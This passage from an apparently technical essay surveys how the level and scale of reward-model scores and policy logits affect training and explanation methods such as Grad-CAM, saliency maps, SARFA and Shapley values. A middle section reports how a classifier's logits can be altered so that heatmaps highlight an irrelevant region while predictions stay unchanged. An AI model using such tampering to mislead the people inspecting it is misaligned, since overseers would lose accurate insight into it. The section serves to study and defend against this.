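*DeepSeekMath* also compared GRPO with a method that reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores incorrect ones. GRPO did better on two mathematics benchmarks, which the paper attributes to reinforcing and penalising answers by different amounts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score's size, though, because GRPO also pushes the model away from bad answers and the other method doesn't.

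### Evidence from training

The strongest evidence that size matters in practice comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They distinguish a reward model's accuracy, which depends only on how it ranks pairs of answers, from its *reward variance*, which is the variance of its scores over the answers a given chatbot is likely to produce. For two answers y and y′ that the chatbot writes independently to the same prompt,

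reward variance = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

so it measures the typical size of the margins.

Low variance in the reward provably makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. This happens because a chatbot's probabilities come from a softmax, and the gradient of the average score shrinks towards zero when all the likely answers score about the same. A reward model could rank every answer correctly and still make training slow if nearly all its large margins were between answers that the chatbot never writes.

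To test this, the researchers used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences and built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. They put all the models on a common scale so that differences in variance wouldn't just reflect the choice of unit, then used each model to train a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters.

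| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59 to 66% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.11 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the learned models. A ranking explanation would be identical for the true reward and its squeezed version, so it would not help explain why training on the squeezed version was slow.

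After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the learned models and could even fall. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

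Multiplying all the scores by a constant did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. Razin and colleagues suggest that the multiplication also scales the noise in the estimated gradient. The result is consistent with the formula for the best policy, because the formula describes where training ends, not how quickly it gets there. It also supports the conclusion that explaining the relative sizes of the margins matters more than explaining their unit.

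A follow-up, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, shows how one score can hold up training. In their simplified setting, each answer has its own logit, which grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average score).

Suppose a chatbot gives B 60 percent of the time, C 39 percent and A only 1 percent. The average score is 6.4, so A's logit grows at a rate of 0.016 and B's at 0.345. Although A scores higher, training mostly reinforces B. If B scored 5.6 instead of 7, it would still rank between A and C, but A's logit would grow at 0.024 and B's at 0.009, so training would favour A from the start.

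The researchers prove that a mediocre answer can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They also trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. Ranking accuracy poorly predicted which reward model would bring the largest improvement, with correlations below 0.4 and sometimes below zero. They then tried a measure that doesn't count a ranking error if the wrongly favoured answers still score below the language model's average. This usually predicted improvement better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4, so how scores compare with the average is at most part of what ranking accuracy misses.

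*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two Bradley-Terry reward models, one trained on the share of annotators who preferred each answer and the other on the majority's choice alone. The majority-trained model had larger margins because its training data treated a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one. The two models were similarly good at picking the best of n answers, but when the researchers used them to train chatbots with PPO, the chatbot trained with the majority-trained model soon got worse.

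Larger margins have the same effect as a smaller β, so they could explain the decline by letting the chatbot drift further. But PPO also produces answers unlike those that best-of-n sampling chooses from, and the two models may rank PPO's answers differently. A third model, which estimated both a mean score and its uncertainty, did similarly in best-of-n sampling and also got worse under PPO.

Scale caused practical difficulties well before these studies. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) rescaled their reward model every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they chose by experiment and describe as important for stable training. Rescaling doesn't change the best way to play, but it can affect whether an agent learns it. Their agents also learned from expert play, through a loss that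 required the expert's action to be worth more than others by a fixed amount. How hard this requirement is to meet depends on the unit of reward.

Some researchers now train scorers to get the sizes of scores right. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, give the example of three answers whose true scores are 5, 2 and 1. Kendall's tau treats swapping the top two as no worse than swapping the bottom two, although the top two are much further apart. They penalize their judge more for misranking answers whose true scores are further apart, and also reward it for matching the overall distribution of true scores.

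### Pass marks and calibration

Suppose a developer accepts any answer that scores at least 7.5. A passes with 8 points, but it would have only 3 without the 5 points for code. The correct 400-word answer about cooking fails with 4 points, although it would beat A if topic didn't count. Explaining A's margin over B wouldn't explain why A passes and the cooking answer fails. The developer could avoid the problem by setting a separate pass mark for each prompt, relative to a reference answer, as Wang and colleagues do when they define a good answer.

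The score's level has a clearer meaning in classifiers and verifiers trained on labelled examples, because σ turns their scores into probabilities. Such a scorer is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that 90 percent of the answers it rates at 0.9 are correct. Developers often rely on calibration when they choose a pass mark. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, they should accept only answers with a probability above 0.9.

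If a calibrated verifier's scores all double, an answer with a 75 percent chance of being correct, or odds of 3 to 1, gets a score that implies odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent, because doubling the score squares the odds. Answers that are wrong a quarter of the time now reach the pass mark. The ranking of answers and each property's share of the score stay the same.

An error in the level can do as much damage. Suppose half the answers in a verifier's training data were correct, but only one in ten is correct where developers use it. If correct and incorrect answers otherwise look the same as in training, the true odds are one ninth of those the verifier reports, so its "90 percent" should be 50 percent. This error comes from the mix of training examples, not from anything in a particular answer. It may appear in the network as a constant such as b_r, the last term in the decomposition of a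 score, which explanations of margins leave out.

Fang and colleagues' results show that reward models with similar ranking accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. They trained two more Bradley-Terry models on another dataset, again using either vote shares or majorities, and tested both on a benchmark of preference pairs. The models chose the preferred answer 59.2 and 59.5 percent of the time. But their cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 0.73 for the model trained on vote shares and 1.25 for the one trained on majorities. A scorer that always gave each answer a 50 percent chance would get 0.69, so the majority-trained model was far too confident.

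Fang and colleagues also propose a way to fix a score's level and scale. Their scorer gives each answer a mean quality r and a standard deviation s. As with Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons leave the level of r open. Here they also leave the scale open, because multiplying every r and s by the same positive number leads to the same predictions. The researchers therefore add labels that state whether each answer exceeds two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The model predicts that an answer exceeds threshold τ with probability

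Φ((r − τ) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds them with probabilities of 84 and 50 percent, then r and s must both be about 1.

The labels in the experiments came from another reward model or from language-model judges, so a pass mark based on them is only as meaningful as that source. If the other reward model learned only by comparing responses to the same prompt, its scores may be arbitrarily higher on some prompts than on others, and its labels carry over those differences.

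Pass marks also affect training, because they remove all differences between answers that fail. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting its response with a verb. They rewarded it with either half a point for each constraint it satisfied or one point only if it satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. Both rewards tended to work when the constraints were about equally easy.

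### Matching the explanation to the use

For answer A, the uses in the toy example lead to these explanations:

| Use | What to explain | Prompt | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | whether A ranks first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drift penalty, β = 1 | how strongly training favours A over B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| GRPO | A's advantage in its group | 0 | 1.30 | −0.16 |
| Pass mark of 7.5 | whether A passes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

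The second row is the margin divided by β, which is the logarithm of the factor by which training changes the odds of A against B. In the last row, each property gets an equal share because A would fail if any one of them were missing. That row doesn't show that A passes by only half a point, so a developer would also want an explanation of the raw score. The raw score also needs explaining when people read a verifier's output as a probability, and that explanation should include the constant term and evidence of calibration.

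For pools that mix prompts, a ranking of the whole pool is enough. For training, the margins should come from answers that the chatbot being trained is likely to write, since Razin and colleagues found that the reward model that worked best for one chatbot was not always best for another. If a developer filters answers with a pass mark and then trains on those that pass with GRPO, the 5 points for code belong in the explanation of the filter but not of the training.

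## Whether a policy's outputs are any less ambiguous than a scorer's

The 5 points for code cause trouble because comparisons within a prompt can't determine them. Explanations of decision-makers can have the same problem. Decision-makers output probabilities, which have a fixed meaning, but many explanations start from the logits, which also have an arbitrary part.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

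Suppose a network gives option i the logit fᵢ(x) for input x. If we add the same quantity g(x) to every logit, the probability of option i becomes

e^(fᵢ + g) / Σ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^g e^fᵢ / (e^g Σ e^fⱼ) = e^fᵢ / Σ e^fⱼ,

which is what it was before. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that g can be any function of the input. The gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, so a suitable g can give a logit any gradient at all. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so neither the network's behaviour nor its loss reveals which g it has.

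Suppose a toy language model can output only two words, "Mary" and "John", and has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". It gives Mary a logit of 2 and John a logit of 1, so it chooses Mary with probability σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73. A second model does the same but adds 5 to both logits whenever the sentence contains "office". Its logits are 7 and 6, and it still chooses Mary with probability 0.73. Masking "office" lowers the second model's logit for Mary from 7 to 2, so an explanation of that logit attributes most of it to a word that has no effect on the choice.

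### Why the gradients usually look sensible

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that the saliency maps of ordinary image classifiers tend to highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also encode what images look like. If we read e^fᵢ(x) as proportional to the probability of image x within class i, the gradient of fᵢ shows how to make the image more typical of that class. The function g doesn't affect classification, but it changes this implied distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret expected maps to look sensible when the implied distribution resembles the real one.

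To test this, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with different terms added to the loss. One term moved the implied distribution towards real images, another moved it away, and a third penalised large gradients. They then altered random inputs to raise the logit of a class, and checked whether a separate classifier recognised that class in the results.

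| Classifier | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Pulled towards real images | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Pushed away from real images | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Small gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Next they deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy remained. Maps from the second and fourth classifiers were best at identifying unimportant pixels, and maps from the third were worst. The second and fourth classifiers' maps even identified the pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary classifier better than its own maps did. This suggests that the maps partly show where the object is, which is much the same for every network, rather than how a particular network decides.

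The experiment doesn't isolate g, because the additions to the loss also changed the classifiers' decisions, as the differences in accuracy show.

### A classifier with false heatmaps

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) changed g alone. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer in VGG19, a standard image classifier, and added 10 times that sum to every logit. Then they applied Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by weighting each channel of a layer by how strongly the chosen output depends on it.

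When Lerma and Lucas explained the altered network's logits, the heatmaps highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The heatmaps for the probabilities were the same as before the alteration, and so were the network's predictions. Further training wouldn't remove the alteration, because the loss doesn't depend on it and the gradient through the added connection is therefore zero. Lerma and Lucas warn that somebody could tamper with a public model in this way without anyone noticing.

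*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025), one of two repairs proposed that year, explains the logit of the chosen class minus a summary of the other logits, such as their mean or maximum. Piland, Sweet and Czajka tested it on four networks that they had fine-tuned to produce heatmaps around the image's edges while still classifying correctly. When the method used the mean, fine-tuning changed its heatmaps less than half as much as Grad-CAM's on three networks, but slightly more than Grad-CAM's on the fourth. Grad-CAM++, a variant that explains a single logit, held up about as well, so comparing logits isn't the only thing that can help. Subtracting logits also removes only the g they share, and fine-tuning can change much more than that.

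*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) addresses the ambiguity by adding a separate output for each class, trained to predict whether the image belongs to that class. These outputs are in effect scorers trained on absolute labels, so training determines their levels. But the decision still comes from the original outputs, so the new heatmaps explain a different classifier that uses the same features. The results were mixed. On photographs of cars, Oh and Noh measured how much confidence a VGG-16 network lost when it was given only the highlighted region. Using the new outputs reduced the loss from 56 to 10 percent for Grad-CAM but increased it from 31 to 44 percent for the original class activation mapping method.

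Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, show that even when the values in each class's heatmap add up exactly to that class's logit, one can add the same pattern, whatever it is, to every heatmap without changing the prediction. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's removes the pattern, and these differences are enough to calculate every probability.

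### How large the shared part is in practice

These results show what g could do, but not how much it distorts explanations of unaltered networks. For standard image classifiers, it seems to distort them very little. Piland and colleagues found that subtracting the mean of the other logits left Grad-CAM's heatmaps almost unchanged on four ordinary networks, so the part shared by all the logits can't have contributed much to them.

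Training may explain this. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, and these slopes sum to zero across the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average row of the final readout matrix, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that average toward zero.

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is different. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, report that its raw logit for the target token is around −100. They applied AttnLRP, a method that divides an output among the input tokens so that the shares add up to the output. They then checked whether erasing the supposedly important tokens lowered the target's probability sooner than erasing the unimportant ones. With the raw logit as the thing to explain, AttnLRP passed on only 6 percent of sentences, far below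 the 50 percent expected by chance, because it was mostly explaining the −100. After they subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, it passed on 99 percent. (GPT-2 also uses its readout matrix to represent the input tokens, so training can move the average row, which may be why the shared part is so large.)

### The two free functions compared

The free functions C(x) in a Bradley-Terry reward model and g(x) in a policy both arise because adding the same amount to every score leaves a softmax unchanged. The Bradley-Terry formula is a softmax over the scores of two responses. The free function can depend on anything the alternatives share. Two responses to one prompt share only the prompt, while a policy's alternatives share the whole input because they appear only in its output.

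| Output | The free function can depend on | Input attributions it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | the prompt | those to the prompt |
| Policy logit | the whole input | all of them |
| Value estimate or verifier score | nothing | none |

The free function C(x) in a reward model therefore can't affect how an explanation divides credit among the words of a response. Adding C(x) doesn't change the gradients with respect to those words, and Shapley values assign all of C(x) to the prompt. In a language model, the input at each step includes everything written so far, so the free function g can distort the attribution to any earlier word. In this respect, raw logits are more ambiguous than a reward model's scores.

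The last row assumes that training used absolute targets.

The reward model's advantage is smaller inside the network. Any attention head or MLP sublayer can carry part of C(x), so directly attributing a raw score to components has the same weakness as directly attributing a raw logit.

In another respect, the softmax result overstates the freedom in the logits. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers networks that compute their logits linearly from a final internal state. If two such networks have states of the same size and give the same probabilities, then apart from degenerate cases their logits can differ only by a linear function of that state. This corresponds to adding the same vector c to every row of the readout matrix. An arbitrary g would require changing the earlier layers or adding a connection, as Lerma and Lucas did.

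The same restriction is even tighter for a reward model. If we keep its layers fixed and add c to the head's direction w_r, the comparisons stay the same only if c·(h_A − h_B) = 0 for every pair of responses to the same prompt, whereas in a policy every c works. Zero may be the only c that meets this condition, because any other c would have to pick out something in the internal state that varies between prompts but never between responses to one prompt.

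### Explaining a difference between logits

Researchers who study decision-makers usually avoid the problem by explaining the difference between two logits. The shared g cancels, and what remains is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

fᵢ − fⱼ = log pᵢ − log pⱼ = h·(uᵢ − uⱼ),

where h is the final internal state and uᵢ is the readout row for token i. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) points out that outsiders can calculate this difference even for closed models, because it requires only two log-probabilities, whereas a few log-probabilities aren't enough to recover the raw logits.

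The sentence about John and Mary comes from the best-known example, the indirect-object task. Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 that completes such sentences with the name that occurs only once. Some heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. Others detect the repeated name and suppress it. Researchers usually try to explain the logit for Mary minus the logit for John.

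The logit difference has drawbacks as a target. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that it can grow because the right answer becomes more likely or because the wrong one becomes less likely. The difference also ignores all other options. If the toy model learned the word "the" and gave it a logit of 9, Mary's logit would still exceed John's by 1, but her probability would be below 0.1 percent. A component that raises the logits of all names equally contributes nothing to the difference, although it helps explain why the model chose a name at all.

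The choice of rival therefore determines what is explained. Sometimes a single token isn't enough. In one task, GPT-2 must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 makes sense. Chen and colleagues therefore explained the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the invalid ones.

### Explaining a probability

Explaining a probability also removes g and doesn't require a rival. The main drawback is that probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely move. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a model with two redundant cues for its answer. Removing one cue lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the cue looks unimportant even though the evidence for the answer has dropped considerably.

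In activation patching, measuring probability can hide whole components. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the second "John" in a sentence with "Mary", which changed the right answer from "Mary" to "John". They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the original run into the altered one and measured how far the preference for "Mary" returned. Using the logit difference, they found two "negative name movers", heads that work against the right name, but using probability they found only one. They found the same number of heads with both measures in every other group. "Mary" is already unlikely in the altered sentence, so a head that works against it can lower its probability only slightly. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly for this reason.

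Unlike the difference between two logits, however, probabilities can help separate changes specific to the answer tokens from changes across the whole vocabulary. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) therefore uses both logits and probabilities to study multiple-choice questions.

Another drawback is that components' contributions add up to a logit but not to a probability. *IG-Lens* (2026) avoids this by tracking the probability along a path of gradual changes, which gives each layer a share of the probability.

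The log-odds avoid most of these problems:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = fᵢ − log Σ e^fⱼ, with the sum over all j except i.

The log-odds are again a difference in which g cancels, but they compare the chosen option with everything else the network could have chosen, weighted towards the most likely options. In the example with two cues, the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8, which shows how much the cue mattered. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) also uses log-odds rather than log-probabilities, because a rise in probability from 99 to 99.9999 percent changes the log-probability by only 0.01 but raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 13.8.

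At a given input, the gradients of a probability, its logarithm and its log-odds all point in the same direction. A gradient heatmap rescaled to a fixed range will therefore look the same for all three, unless the gradients are so small that rounding errors dominate. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, therefore suggest that methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits, despite their ambiguity.

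The choice can matter when a method combines gradients from several inputs, since each input then gets a different weight. Consistent with this, when Lerma and Lucas replaced probabilities with log-probabilities, ordinary Grad-CAM's heatmaps barely changed, but those of a version that averages over a series of inputs changed more. Raw logits remain a poor choice for such methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that using logits instead of probabilities gave less faithful attributions in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

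### Who supplies the alternative

Subtracting one logit from another removes their arbitrary offset, and the same is true of reward scores. A policy gives a logit for every option in a single run, so the logits for the alternatives are already available to compare. A reward model gives only one score per run, so someone has to write or sample another response and run the model again to get a second score.

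A policy's output doesn't settle which alternative to compare it with. In Piland and colleagues' tests on ordinary image classifiers, comparing the chosen class with the highest-scoring other class gave clearly different heatmaps from comparing it with the average of the other classes. A language model's built-in alternatives are single tokens, so to ask why a chatbot wrote answer A instead of answer B, we still have to supply B, although the chatbot can generate candidates itself.

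Some scorers do have a built-in alternative. Setpal and Liu note that a classifier with two classes and a single output is already contrastive. This applies to a verifier whose score goes through the sigmoid σ, because the score is the log-odds of "correct" against "incorrect". A judge that chooses between the tokens "A" and "B" also has both options in its output.

A value head has no such alternative. If it estimates that an Atari agent will collect 17 more points, the output doesn't show what to compare 17 with. We could ask why the estimate is 17 rather than 12, as it was a second earlier, or rather than 9, the average for the game. A new enemy on the screen might matter to only one of those answers.

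## What input attribution shows when one agent has both a policy and a value estimate

A game-playing agent can go left or right. Its network estimates that it will collect 10 more points if it goes left and 9 if it goes right, or Q(left) = 10 and Q(right) = 9. Hiding a treasure chest on the screen lowers both estimates by 5. Hiding a ladder on the left lowers only Q(left), by 2. If the value of the situation is the Q of the better action, we get:

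| Hidden object | Q(left) | Q(right) | Value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 9 | 10 | left |
| chest | 5 | 4 | 5 | left |
| ladder | 8 | 9 | 9 | right |

The chest contributes five times as much as the ladder to the value estimate, but the choice depends on the ladder and not on the chest. In this respect the chest resembles the 5 points for code in the toy reward model. Unlike those points, the chest's 5 points are a real prediction about the game, because training fixes the level of a value estimate.

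### Two heatmaps for one network

Actor-critic agents have both a policy (the actor) and a value head (the critic), so researchers can check whether this happens in practice. During training, an action becomes more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it turns out better than the critic's estimate for that state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument" and notes that the actor and critic may have separate networks or share most of their layers. After training, the program picks actions from the policy's probabilities alone, so an object can change the value estimate without changing any action.

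Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made separate heatmaps for the two outputs. Their networks end in a layer that computes one logit for each action and one further number, the value estimate, so the outputs share everything before that layer. To find out how much a region matters, the researchers blurred it:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, M is a mask that fades out with distance from the pixel (i, j), and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain, whereas a grey square would add edges that the game never shows. They then computed

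policy map: S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,
value map: S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²,

where u is the list of action logits and ‖·‖² adds up the squared changes over all the actions.

The two maps often highlighted very different regions. In one Space Invaders scene, the policy map highlighted the alien that the agent was starting to aim at, while the value map still highlighted one the agent had just shot. The value map highlighted the new target later, when the agent fired and a reward was coming. In Breakout, the policy map of a trained agent centred on the ball and paddle. The value map centred on the upper left corner, where the agent digs a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around above them. This makes sense because a tunnel should bring many points almost regardless of the next move, while the next move depends on where the ball is.

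The policy formula doesn't fully isolate the choice, though. If the toy agent used its Q-values as logits, hiding the chest would give S_π = ½(5² + 5²) = 25, and hiding the ladder would give only ½ × 2² = 2. The policy map would make the same mistake as the value map, because it counts changes that all the logits share. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. Subtracting the average change across actions would remove the shared part. (As with image classifiers, the shared part may be small in practice.)

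Squaring also removes the sign, so neither map shows whether an object raises or lowers the output. S_V is in squared points and S_π is in squared logits, so a region brighter on one map than on the other isn't necessarily more important to the first map's output than to the second's.

The researchers ran one test with a known answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that revealed an expert's most probable action, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Other agents got random hints. The two groups' play looked the same, but the maps showed that the first group relied on the hints. When 31 students saw the maps, the share who recognised that the agent without useful hints had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 to 58.1 percent. These agents learned only to predict actions, so the test supports the policy maps but does not check the value maps.

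### Moving the objects instead of blurring them

Researchers usually read such maps as evidence about what an agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found 46 claims of this kind in 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 had further experimental support, and for one of those the support was more saliency maps from other runs. Eight claims, including those about aiming and tunnelling, came from Greydanus and colleagues, and none had experimental support.

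Atrey and colleagues tested three claims by changing the game. They used a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. Their agents were trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm closely related to the one Greydanus and colleagues used.

The first claim, that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, was based on the area around a tunnel often being highly salient. If the claim is right, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers mirrored the bricks, then mirrored the ball and paddle as well, and in other tests slid the bricks sideways. The highlight didn't follow the tunnel reliably, and it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. This is good evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels, although the agent might still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them.

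The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score as a guide to its route. The researchers changed the display in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps,
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps,
- fixing it for the whole game,
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

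All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, while the saliency of the display stayed close to its usual pattern. With the object-masking method, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of these correlations was statistically significant, but their table shows that three were.

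The maps correctly indicated that the policy depended on the display, because changing the display made play worse and the value estimate plays no part in choosing moves. But the maps didn't show how the policy depended on the display or which changes would do the most harm. Michaud and colleagues found a similar gap in Seaquest, where saliency identified the score display but didn't predict how much agents would lose without it.

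The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. With object masking, the researchers found almost no relation between distance and saliency. They report the same for blurring, but their figures show that closer enemies tended to be more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one enemy showed a clear relation, and it was weak. So something that usually accompanies a nearby enemy may have caused the pattern. They didn't test whether the agent avoided nearby enemies, so the result doesn't show that it ignored them.

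It is hard to tell what these experiments imply for each output because the measurements don't separate the policy from the value estimate. The example heatmaps for Breakout show the policy in blue and the value estimate in red, but Atrey and colleagues never state which output the Amidar figures describe. They define the blur method by changes in the policy and the object-masking method by changes in Q-values, which an A2C agent doesn't produce. The experiments therefore give reason to distrust explanations based on saliency maps alone, but no reason to trust policy maps more than value maps.

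### Keeping only what affects the chosen move

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) tried to fix the saliency maps themselves. In one of their chess examples, White plays a bishop to b6, trapping two black pieces. Earlier methods mark the white queen as important because removing her makes every white move much worse, even though she has no part in the trap and so doesn't explain why White chose the bishop move.

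Their method, SARFA, starts by turning the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measuring how much the chosen move's share falls when a piece disappears:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), with P(s, a) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ e^Q(s,b),

where â is the chosen move, s the original position and s′ the position without the piece. Removing the queen lowers all the Q-values about equally, so Δp is near 0. The method then looks at the other moves. It computes their shares among themselves, leaving out â, and measures how far these shifted using the KL divergence D. The final saliency is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

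S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D).

In the toy game, the chest gets S = 0. Hiding the ladder lowers the share for going left from 0.73 to 0.27, so Δp is 0.46. There is only one other action, so D is 0 and K is 1. The ladder therefore gets S = 0.63.

K is meant to lower the scores of pieces that mainly affect other moves. In the bishop example, removing a black pawn on c6 would make the move to b4 better without changing the value of the move to b6, so Puri and colleagues regard the pawn as irrelevant. But the pawn is a good answer to why White moved the bishop to b6 instead of b4, because it makes b4 worse. SARFA is therefore better at showing what makes a move good than at explaining a choice between two moves.

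The softmax also makes the results depend on the unit of Q. If an engine measures Q in hundredths of a pawn, the best move's lead of one pawn becomes a lead of 100, and its share is almost exactly 1. If removing a piece then cut that lead to a tenth of a pawn, the share would hardly change.

To evaluate SARFA, the researchers collected 100 chess puzzles with a single correct move and asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered. SARFA reached an AUC of 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen marked piece had a 92 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. It did better than two earlier methods, and better than Δp or K alone. They also gave 40 club-level players 15 puzzles, with or without maps:

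| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

Players did worse with maps from either older method than with no map. (Puri and colleagues write that the last method helped slightly, which contradicts their figures.) These results are strong evidence that removing shared changes makes maps more useful to people, but weaker evidence that the maps are faithful. A map can score well by highlighting what a good player would notice, whether or not the program relied on it. The program in these tests was Stockfish 10, which searches ahead and rates positions with a heuristic, so the results don't compare two outputs of one network. For neural-network agents, Puri and colleagues offer only example maps.

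### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Shapley values can mislead in the same way as blurring if a researcher applies them to the value estimate and treats the result as an explanation of behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example from noughts and crosses. An agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and every position has a value of 0. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent has to block. The Shapley values for the value estimate are 0 for all nine squares because nothing on the board changes the prediction, yet an agent that couldn't see the opponent's two marks might lose.

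The researchers therefore separate three quantities. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), they call them behaviour, predictions and outcomes. For a set C of visible features in state s, they define

behaviour: the average of π(a|S) over states S that match s on C,
prediction: the average of V(S) over the same states,
outcome: the return from s if the agent sees only C whenever it is in s, and everything elsewhere.

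The averages weight each state by how often the agent visits it. Each definition gives a different v(C) for the Shapley formula. Only the outcome reflects how an agent with less information would act differently and might receive less reward.

Their clearest example is a car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but turning left would lead to the destination just as quickly. At the second junction the sign points left and says 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Each move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the returns from the two junctions are 8 and 9. The sign's direction and its distance get equal attributions, because each is enough to tell the junctions apart:

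| Junction | Probability of the chosen turn | Predicted return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 each | −0.25 each | 0 |
| Second | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 2.5 each |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the return. It lowers the prediction from 8.5, the average of the two junctions, to 8. At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the sign would turn at random and average 4 points, so seeing the sign adds 5 points, which are divided between the two features.

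The signs of the attributions can conflict. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, an agent's first guess produces a clue that leaves two possible codes. The clue gets a large positive attribution for the agent's next guess and for its return, because the agent would do worse without it, but a large negative attribution for the predicted return, because a luckier clue would have left only one code.

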